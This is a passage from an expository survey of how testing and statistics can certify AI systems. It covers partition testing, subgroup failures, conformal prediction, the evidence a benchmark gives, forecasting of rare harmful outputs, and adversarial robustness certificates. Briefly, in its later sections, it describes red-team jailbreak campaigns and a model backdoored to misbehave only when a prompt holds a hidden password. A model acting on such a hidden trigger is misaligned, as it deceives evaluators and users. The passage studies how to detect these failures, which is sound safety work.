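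Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, defended partition testing on statistical grounds and disputed some of the earlier negative conclusions about it. Böhme and Paul later showed that random testing can be faster than testing with even a perfect partition if the partition method takes too long per test. They imagined a method that always picks its next test from a homogeneous class it hasn't tried yet, and asked how quickly it would reach classes that together hold 90% of all inputs. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, random testing can be expected to reach that point sooner unless the ideal method takes less than 41 milliseconds per test, including analysis.

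### Looking for failures and building confidence

All these comparisons measure the chance of finding a failure. Hamlet and Taylor insist that testers also aim to gain confidence that a program will work in daily use, and that this aim calls for different tests. A tester looking for failures should choose strange inputs that are likely to cause them, while tests meant to build confidence have to resemble ordinary use, which requires a record or model of what users do.

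Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a program must pass about 4.6 million tests drawn from ordinary use to give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses. A tester who divides the inputs into 100 classes and sees one success in each can be highly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Choosing the classes cleverly doesn't make up for running so few tests.

Finding many failures doesn't necessarily make a program much more reliable either. Suppose one method finds ten faults that each cause one failure in a hundred million uses, and another finds a single fault that causes one in every thousand. Fixing all ten faults prevents one failure in ten million uses, while fixing the single fault prevents one in every thousand. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, therefore compared testing methods by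 how reliable the program is after programmers fix the failures found. Failure-seeking tests did better in some cases, and tests that imitate ordinary use did better in others.

Passing a failure-seeking test also means much less once programmers have fixed the faults it found. Hamlet and Taylor are particularly suspicious of release tests assembled from old debugging tests, because small classes with many failures help programmers find faults but are the wrong classes for building confidence. Similarly, if developers train a chatbot to refuse a known list of jailbreaks and it then refuses them all, the training worked on those prompts, but this is only weak evidence that the chatbot will refuse the next jailbreak.

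Partitions can still be useful. Hamlet and Taylor's simulations favored them when they picked out regions with high failure rates, and testers often have a good idea of where those regions are. For example, programmers commonly make mistakes at boundaries. A tester who makes a separate class of orders worth exactly £200 will find the faulty discount with a single test, whereas a random order from the original class of 411 would find it about 4% of the time. If every class gets at least one random test, the chance of finding a failure is at least as high as the failure rate of the class that fails most often.

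Hamlet and Taylor propose *suspicion testing*, which concentrates tests on the parts of a program most likely to be faulty. These parts include code by the least experienced programmer on the project, code that has failed before, code changed late, and code that makes its designer uneasy. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest ranking classes by past failures or complexity and giving more tests to the classes ranked highest. They advise against putting every test in the most suspect class, because that would miss any fault elsewhere.

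Classes aimed at particular faults matter most for catastrophic failures. These can be so rare that no random sample of practical size would include one, and Hamlet and Taylor say that partition testing is the only way to address them. But testers can aim only at faults they have thought of. There is a partition that would expose every fault in the program, but nobody can construct it without already knowing the faults.

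### Five working tests for a class

The five tests below for a good class combine results from this debate with Goodman's point that only some descriptions are projectible. No one in the debate offers such a checklist. The tests apply to prompts as well as invoices.

1. **Someone stated the class before seeing the results.** When a class turns out to be mixed, a tester can always redraw it afterward so that the failures fall outside. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to an archer in a joke by the cartoonist Walt Kelly, who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow. If an assistant fails in Swahili and its developer narrows the claim to requests in English, the narrower claim may well be true, but it needs new tests.

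2. **We can check membership without seeing the output.** "Requests that the assistant refuses" is a perfectly homogeneous class, and it can't help anyone predict what the assistant will do. The cells of the triangle table have the same defect, because we have to run the program to find out which cell a triangle belongs to.

3. **The members are alike to a stated degree.** Full homogeneity is rare, so a claim should say how much variation it allows. Suppose we know that at least 99% of a class behaves the same way, but not whether that majority passes or fails. One randomly chosen member will then mislead us about the majority at most 1% of the time. It still tells us almost nothing about the remaining members, and in a class of a billion prompts there could be ten million of those.

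4. **There is a reason for the likeness.** For the invoice program, the reason was that the code applied one formula throughout the class. A language model offers no such easy reason, because it runs largely the same instructions on every prompt, and grouping prompts by their path through the code would put nearly all of them in one class. The reason has to come from somewhere else, such as how developers trained the model or what researchers have learned about its internal workings. Without such a reason, the class may be no more projectible than "grue".

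5. **The inputs that the system meets in use fall inside the class.** A tester could prove that the invoice program is right about every order for zero or more of each product. If the company then starts to record returned goods as negative quantities, the program will still produce a total for each return, and the proof will not cover any of them.

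## What can statistics promise about a class, its subgroups and its rare failures?

A random sample can support a conclusion about a whole class even if nobody knows why the members of the class are alike. But parts of the class may behave very differently from the class as a whole. Suppose an assistant handles 95% of requests correctly, and 5% of the requests are in Swahili. That overall figure fits an assistant that makes mistakes at the same rate in every language, but it also fits one that gets every Swahili request wrong and every other request right.

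The worst case is easy to calculate. If a system fails on a share *f* of a class, and a subgroup makes up a share *s* of that class, all the failures could be in the subgroup, so

$$\text{failure rate in the subgroup} \;\le\; \frac{f}{s}.$$

If the overall failure rate is 5%, a subgroup containing half the inputs can fail at most 10% of the time. That limit rises to 50% for a subgroup containing a tenth of the inputs, and to 100% for one containing a twentieth.

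### Hidden subgroups in medical images

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the program's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain.

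The researchers scored the program by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The program's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Apparently, it had partly learned to detect the drains used to treat the condition. Patients without drains most need a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

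The same team found a milder case in a program that detects hip fractures. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist had labeled subtle. Those 38 were too few to lower the overall figure much.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label them, but they will miss any they haven't thought of. A person can look through the errors for patterns, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains, but rare patterns are easy to overlook. An algorithm can cluster the cases by the program's internal representation of them, and a person can then inspect the clusters with many errors. Clustering worked fairly well on the collapsed lungs, where 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. It didn't produce a meaningful separation on a set of bone X-rays.

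The problem is still open. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the patient records that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that clustering can miss failures because training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a machine took the image. The network's internal representation may then not separate the cases that such variation affects.

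### Coverage on average and coverage for everyone

Statisticians have studied how much anyone can promise about subgroups, mainly for programs that predict a range of values. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drop in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. The range *covers* the outcome if the actual drop falls inside it. *Marginal coverage* of 95% means that the doctor's ranges are right for 95% of patients on average. *Conditional coverage* of 95% means that they are right 95% of the time for patients with any given combination of age, symptoms and so on. Marginal coverage would allow the ranges to be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%.

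A method called split conformal prediction achieves marginal coverage with very few assumptions:

1. Use part of the data to build any rule that predicts the drop in blood pressure.
2. Apply the rule to patients whose data played no part in building it, say 999 of them, and record the size of each error.
3. Find the 950th smallest error.
4. For a new patient, give the predicted drop plus or minus that amount.

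If the new patient comes from the same population, the rule's error for them is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when compared with the other 999 errors. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 950th smallest of those 999. This holds however bad the rule is, although a bad rule will give very wide ranges.

A useful guarantee of conditional coverage is impossible under the same assumptions. When patients' features vary continuously, no patient in the data exactly matches the new one, so without further assumptions the new patient's outcome could be anything. Earlier work had proved that any method that guarantees conditional coverage in this setting must give ranges of infinite average width.

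Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker promise, 95% coverage in every subgroup that holds at least a tenth of the population. One way to keep it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. By the inequality above, the ranges can then miss at most 0.5% ÷ 0.1 = 5% of any such subgroup. This seems like a crude solution, but the paper's main theorem is that no method can do essentially better. Write α for the permitted miss rate, δ for the smallest share a subgroup may have, and *L(q)* for the smallest average width that gives coverage *q* overall, for someone who knows the population exactly. Any method that keeps the promise for every possible population must satisfy

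$$\text{average width} \;\ge\; \inf_{0\le c\le 1}\; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L(1-c\alpha\delta).$$

The *c* accounts for a strategy in which the method widens its ranges further but sometimes, at random, gives an empty range. If the errors follow a normal curve, this strategy doesn't help, and the bound is the width needed for 99.5% coverage. That is 2.81 standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96, or 43% wider. To protect every subgroup that holds a hundredth of the population, the ranges would have to be 78% wider than the same 1.96 baseline.

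The theorem holds because "every subgroup" includes groups that nobody would think of. Suppose the ranges miss 1% of patients. If the patients' features vary continuously, we can use those features to pick out any set of patients in a finite sample, including exactly the patients the ranges missed. If we then add other patients until the group holds a tenth of the sample, the ranges miss 10% of the group, twice the promised limit. We can assemble this group only after seeing the results, as with the group of people who score 80% but turn out not to have the outcome.

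The guarantee becomes practical if we limit which subgroups it covers. We usually measure how rich a family of groups is by its *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. A family *shatters* a set of points if, for every subset of those points, some group in the family contains that subset and none of the set's other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter.

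Age bands, for example, have VC dimension 2. Given two patients aged 20 and 40, we can draw a band that contains both, either one alone, or neither. The dimension is no higher because, with a third patient aged 60, no band contains the first and third without the second. If each patient has *d* numerical features, the family of groups of the form "everyone within some distance of a given point" has VC dimension *d* + 1. The family of all possible subgroups has no finite VC dimension.

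Barber and colleagues adapted split conformal prediction to a limited family of groups by giving each patient the widest margin required by any sufficiently large group containing them. If the family's VC dimension is far below δ*n*/(log *n*)², where *n* is the number of patients used to set the margins, the ranges are nearly as narrow as this approach could make them with full knowledge of the population. With 10,000 patients and groups of at least a tenth of the population (δ = 0.1), that expression is about 12, though the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. Under slightly stronger conditions, if the VC dimension is 2*n* + 2 or more, the ranges must be as wide as they would be if the promise covered all subgroups.

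### Groups named in advance

Often we can simply list the groups we care about. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method that gives the desired coverage in every group on such a list. An older method, Mondrian conformal prediction, sets a separate margin for each group, so it can't handle a woman of 30 who belongs both to "women" and to "people under 40". The newer method allows groups to overlap. If the list *𝒢* contains |*𝒢*| groups and the method has data on *n* people, its basic version guarantees

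$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \text{coverage in group } G \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal G|}{(n+1)\Pr(G)}.$$

With 20 groups and 10,000 people, coverage in a group with a tenth of the population is between 95% and 97%. For a group with a hundredth of the population, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the formula still guarantees at least 95% coverage but no longer rules out needlessly wide ranges. A randomized version gives exactly 95% coverage.

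These guarantees average over the data that the method might have received, so the ranges from one particular dataset can do worse. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) audit one fixed system instead. In a simulated example, they checked prediction ranges with a target of 90% overall coverage on all 1,275 intervals of a single feature with endpoints at multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 5. From 4,000 data points, they could say with 95% confidence that no interval of length 1 had coverage below 80.2% and none of length 2 below 83.0%. The confidence applies to all the intervals at once, so an auditor can search for the worst one and still rely on its bound.

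Cherian and Candès treat certifying a group and flagging it as separate tasks. They audited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, on 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. To flag groups whose rate of false alarms was more than five percentage points above average, they used a procedure that holds the expected share of mistaken flags to 10%. They considered a looser standard acceptable for flagging than for certifying because wrongly certifying a group is worse than wrongly flagging it.

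For programs that output probabilities, the corresponding guarantee is *multicalibration*, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced. It requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated on every group in a chosen family. The predictor in Hu's example, which was calibrated by race and age but not by sex, fails if men and women are among those groups. An algorithm can repair the predictor much as Reconcile does, by correcting the scores of one group at a time. Each correction reduces the predictor's average squared error, so the process must end.

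The 2017 paper argues that giving a subgroup's members the same score as everyone else is arguably discriminatory if we could have identified the subgroup in advance. The "computationally identifiable" groups in its title are those that a reasonably simple calculation can pick out. Women are such a group in Hu's example, so multicalibration would protect Emily. But someone still has to record the features that the calculation uses. If nobody had labeled the chest drains and the program's inputs didn't reveal them, no choice of family would have helped.

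### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* of them independently. The chance that every test passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}.$$

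The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For a failure rate of 1%, the exact answer is 299 tests. Conversely, if *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formally stating it in 1983.

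Those 299 tests provide little evidence about any one subgroup. If a group makes up a twentieth of the inputs, about 15 of the tests will fall in it, and 15 tests without a failure only bound its failure rate at 18%. A developer who wants the 1% bound for each of 20 groups needs 299 tests in every group, or 5,980 in all.

Even that isn't enough to claim that all 20 groups are below 1%. Each group with a rate of 1% has nearly a 5% chance of passing its tests by luck. If all 20 had that rate, there would be about a 64% chance of at least one passing by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 20 and require 99.75% confidence for each group. This takes 597 clean tests per group, or 11,940 in total.

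A joint claim about 20 groups requires only about twice as many tests per group as a claim about one group, because the number of tests needed in each group grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. But the total becomes unmanageable when we combine attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million combinations, and testing each combination 299 times would take over 300 million tests.

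### What a clean benchmark can certify

The rule of three bounds a failure rate, but a regulator may want to know how much a test with no failures should change their beliefs. Kaur calculates this by comparing the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at some rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. The examples assume 520 independent prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests. If none of the 520 answers is harmful, the upper bound on the rate is 0.57%, or one in 174.

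Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and we start out thinking the two equally likely. A clean run has about a 0.5% chance at the higher rate and a 7.4% chance at the lower one, so after seeing one we should give the higher rate only a 7% probability. If the candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean run are 59% and 77%, and the probability of the higher rate should fall only from 50% to about 44%. When harm is this rare, a clean run is weak evidence for the lower rate because it is likely at either rate.

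The table shows how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would produce none at all.

| True rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these calculations both to criticize and to defend benchmarks. With 520 prompts, a run with no harmful answers is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the higher of the two candidate rates is above about 0.13%. At a rate of 1%, we would expect about five harmful answers, so seeing only one favors the lower rate. Below 0.13%, the single harmful answer is the stronger evidence.

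How rare can harm be before a clean benchmark is nearly useless? Suppose nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, and we ask only that a clean run halve the odds of the higher rate against half that rate. The smallest rate for which this works is

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{100{,}000\times 0.5} \approx 1.4 \text{ in } 100{,}000.$$

Ten million requests at that rate would still produce about 140 harmful answers. For any danger rarer than this, Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare.

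Halving the odds is also a weak standard. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 915 prompts without a failure at a failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Benchmark prompts often come from templates, which makes these figures optimistic. If the prompts come in groups of 25 that share a template, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. A run with no failures, whatever its size, limits the failure rate only for prompts drawn the same way as the benchmark's.

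Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per test. Suppose an expert team, starting fresh each time, gets harmful answers from 90% of models with a certain weakness and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by nine. Kaur estimates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match this at a rate of 0.1%. If the team still breaks 90% of weak models but also breaks 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns together provide less evidence than that single one. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't make a failed attack reassuring. Evaluators also need to know the team's success rates against models already known to be weak and models already known to be acceptable, and they must count a campaign of a hundred connected prompts as one trial.

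### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only passes and failures leaves out how likely the model was to fail. Two prompts may both get a refusal, even though the model had a one in a hundred chance of answering the first and a one in a trillion chance of answering the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behavior its *elicitation probability*. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they use these probabilities to forecast failures that haven't yet occurred in testing.

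Researchers can estimate this by sampling many responses to the same prompt. For one specific response, they can calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities. The forecast then relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which is also used to predict the hundred-year flood from shorter records of river levels.

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the test set.
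2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that matters in use, such as one prompt in 90,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000, so a developer who saw no failures in the first 1,000 prompts would still have good reason to worry.

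Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, since they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

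They also forecast the chance of at least one bad response across all the prompts, which can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution and differ only in number. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and changes tactics breaks that assumption. The method also assumes that the straight line continues. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, an unusual test set can tilt it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts that reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because calculating the true answer for billions of prompts would have required too much computation.

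A model might also behave badly only when a prompt contains a certain password. If none of the test prompts contains it, their elicitation probabilities may not reveal the problem, and the extrapolated line will miss it. The forecast is therefore most believable for failures whose probability rises gradually from one prompt to the next.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) posed a narrower problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their problem, *low probability estimation*, is to estimate the probability of an output too rare to turn up in random samples, given the model and an exact mathematical description of how its inputs arise. They used transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, with only one to four layers. Each target output was a single token that the model would rank first on between one in 100,000 and one in a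 billion inputs.

One approach, *importance sampling*, has the tester favor inputs that produce the rare output token, then give each hit less weight to correct for this. If certain inputs come up 1,000 times as often as they normally would, each hit among them counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, splits the network's internal state for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This way, 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial states, some of which may produce the rare token. In Wu and Hilton's tests, both approaches beat ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation.

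Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, the search for inputs often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. Recombining internal states treats the two parts as independent when they may not be, and it tends to give estimates that are too high. Their own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as five steps with a 1 in 10 chance each make up a 1 in 100,000 event. It was often more accurate when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates heavily, the tendency of recombination to overestimate became an advantage, so an auditor of catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer it.

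Later researchers applied similar ideas to a single prompt, where the rarity comes from the random choice of tokens in the response. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model until it produces the rare response more often, then use the original model's probabilities to correct the count. On two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, they estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one type of event rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. Its errors could still be large. On GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for events that rare were within about a factor of 16 of the true value. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and shift sampling toward partly written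 responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event. They report better efficiency on safety-related tasks with modern large models as well as small ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, now hopes to avoid running any samples through the model. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate approximately how each layer of a simple network transforms it. They estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, which would usually include no such cases.

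However, the networks in that experiment were untrained, with random weights. Training gives a network structure that the calculation doesn't yet account for, and a hidden password would be part of that structure. A 2026 overview of ARC's research, which its author presents as a personal view, proposes recording the structure as it forms during training, but says the group doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example. The overview also says that someone must still sample real inputs, because analyzing a model's weights can't reveal how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice.

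## What does a robustness guarantee around one input cover?

Sampling can bound how often a system fails on a class of inputs, but it can't show that the system never fails. Researchers have had the most success proving this stronger claim for robustness neighborhoods, the very small classes that surround a single input.

Interest in these neighborhoods grew out of *adversarial examples*. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a neural network classified correctly and changed their pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the network then misclassified them. If an attacker can do this to almost any photograph, a high score on ordinary photographs doesn't show that the network is safe from attack.

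A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, so we can measure the difference between two images with a *norm*, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0, which researchers treat as a norm although it isn't strictly one, counts how many pixels changed, however large the changes. For a norm Lp and a radius ε, the neighborhood of an input *x* is the ball

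$$B_p(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\},$$

and the robustness claim is that the classifier gives every image in the ball the same answer as *x*.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, horses and trucks. Each photograph has 3,072 color values between 0 and 255, and the usual limit lets an attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8. Each value then has up to 17 options, so a ball can contain 17^3072, or about 10^3,780, images.

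### One label for the whole ball

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules that more than fifty papers had followed. The attacker receives a random image from the data, changes it by at most ε, and wins if the classifier's answer differs from the original image's label. One human label therefore supplies the required answer for the whole ball of images within ε of the original, and nobody has to look at the changed images. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because working out the right answer for each new test input usually takes a lot of effort.

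This relies on an assumption that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state explicitly: no change of size ε or less alters the true label. The reasoning then has the same form as Hamlet and Taylor's proof about triangles, with *P(x)* now the classifier's answer and *S(x)* the correct one. For any *x′* in the ball around *x*,

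$$P(x') = P(x) = S(x) = S(x').$$

A proof about the classifier establishes that it gives every input *x′* in the ball around *x* the same label it gives *x*. One test establishes that the classifier's label for *x* matches the human label. It is an assumption that the correct label for *x′* is the same as for *x*. If all three hold, the ball is a homogeneous class and the single test at its center was enough.

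Researchers call a proof of the first equality a *certificate*. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that people easily mistake it for a proof of the second equality too. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, but the answer may be wrong throughout the ball. A classifier that gave the same answer to every image would have a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered to get a wrong answer can also have a certificate, which then shows only that the wrong answer is stable. Researchers have the labels for a benchmark, so they can exclude certificates for wrong answers. A company that receives a customer's photograph can compute a certificate for it but has no label to check the answer against.

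### Proofs from the network's arithmetic

An *exact* method determines whether the network gives any image in the ball a different answer from the image at the center. It turns the network into a set of equations and inequalities and searches for a solution. The problem is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any method to be fast on every large network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that exact methods hadn't scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values.

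*Conservative* methods are faster because they only compute a range that is sure to contain each internal value. Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The first layer computes *u* = *a* + *b* and *v* = *a* − *b*, and the network answers "cat" if *u* − *v* is above 0.3. Interval bound propagation, the simplest conservative method, computes ranges one layer at a time. It gives 0.7 to 1.1 for *u* and 0.1 to 0.5 for *v*, and therefore 0.2 to 1.0 for *u* − *v*. Since 0.2 is below 0.3, the method can't certify the answer. But *u* − *v* equals 2*b*, which never falls below 0.4, so the network answers "cat" everywhere in the ball. The computed range is too wide because the method treats *u* and *v* as independent, although both depend on *a* and *b*.

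A conservative method may therefore return no certificate even when no adversarial example exists. The looseness in its bounds tends to build up from layer to layer. Developers can train a network to keep its bounds tight, or use tighter bounds that take longer to compute. Even so, Cullen and colleagues consider these methods infeasible for complex models and high-dimensional data because of the time and memory they require. Research in the field continues, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered tools, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

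### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network's internal values at all. It builds a new classifier out of the original network:

1. Add random noise to every value in the image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original network on the noisy copy and record its answer.
3. Repeat this many times and return the most common answer.

Let *p_A* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and *p_B* the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the new classifier's answer stays the same for every image within an L2 distance of

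$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the network answers "cat" for 90% of the cloud. An attacker who moves the image moves the cloud with it. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary with the whole cat region on one side. Since 90% of the cloud is on that side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the center. The attacker has to move the image that far before half the cloud crosses the boundary and "cat" loses its majority. If the regions have any other shape,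 the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

This distance is for color values rescaled to between 0 and 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, an attacker could reach a distance of 0.64 by changing 100 values by about 16 each, or a single value by 163.

The guarantee applies to the new classifier, so anyone who wants it must run the original network many times for each image. It also holds only with a stated confidence, because *p_A* must be estimated from a sample, and the sample size limits the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that *p_A* is at least 99.7%, which gives a radius of about 1.37 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies in full agreement, the radius is still only about 2.0.

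More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which no other certified method could handle at the time. They certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. The extra noise for the larger radius lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% to 44%.

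### How robust image classifiers are now

Most published robustness figures come from attacks rather than proofs. Researchers run a standard set of attack programs on each test image and report *robust accuracy*, the share of images that the model classifies correctly both before and after every attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes that this is an upper bound on the true share, because a better attack might succeed. The bound has often been loose. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three reanalyses had shown by 2018 that 18 proposed defenses were less robust than their inventors reported.

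*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published up to 2024 with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under the usual limit on changes to the image. It classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The averages across robust models are much lower.

| Collection and L∞ limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Accuracy lost compared with an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
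|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The claim for each ball covers every image in it, but robust accuracy is an average over test images. A robust accuracy of 75% means that at least one ball in four contains an image that the model gets wrong.

The figure also applies to only one norm. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes an attack that may change any 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels by any amount. The attack reduced accuracy to below 10% for a model trained against L∞ changes and for another trained against L2 changes. A model trained against changes to a few pixels kept an accuracy of about a third.

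### When the right answer changes inside the ball

The third equality, between the correct answers for *x* and *x′*, fails if some image in the ball actually shows something else. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies *invariance-based adversarial examples*, in which the correct answer has changed but the classifier's answer hasn't.

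Tramèr and colleagues made such examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. To alter an 8, their program finds the image of a different digit that is closest to it after small shifts and rotations, then makes the 8 more like that image, within the limit. Forty people labeled the altered images, mixed in with unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21% of images with an L∞ limit of 0.3 and on 37% with a limit of 0.4. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, and 88% of these changes succeeded at the 0.4 limit.

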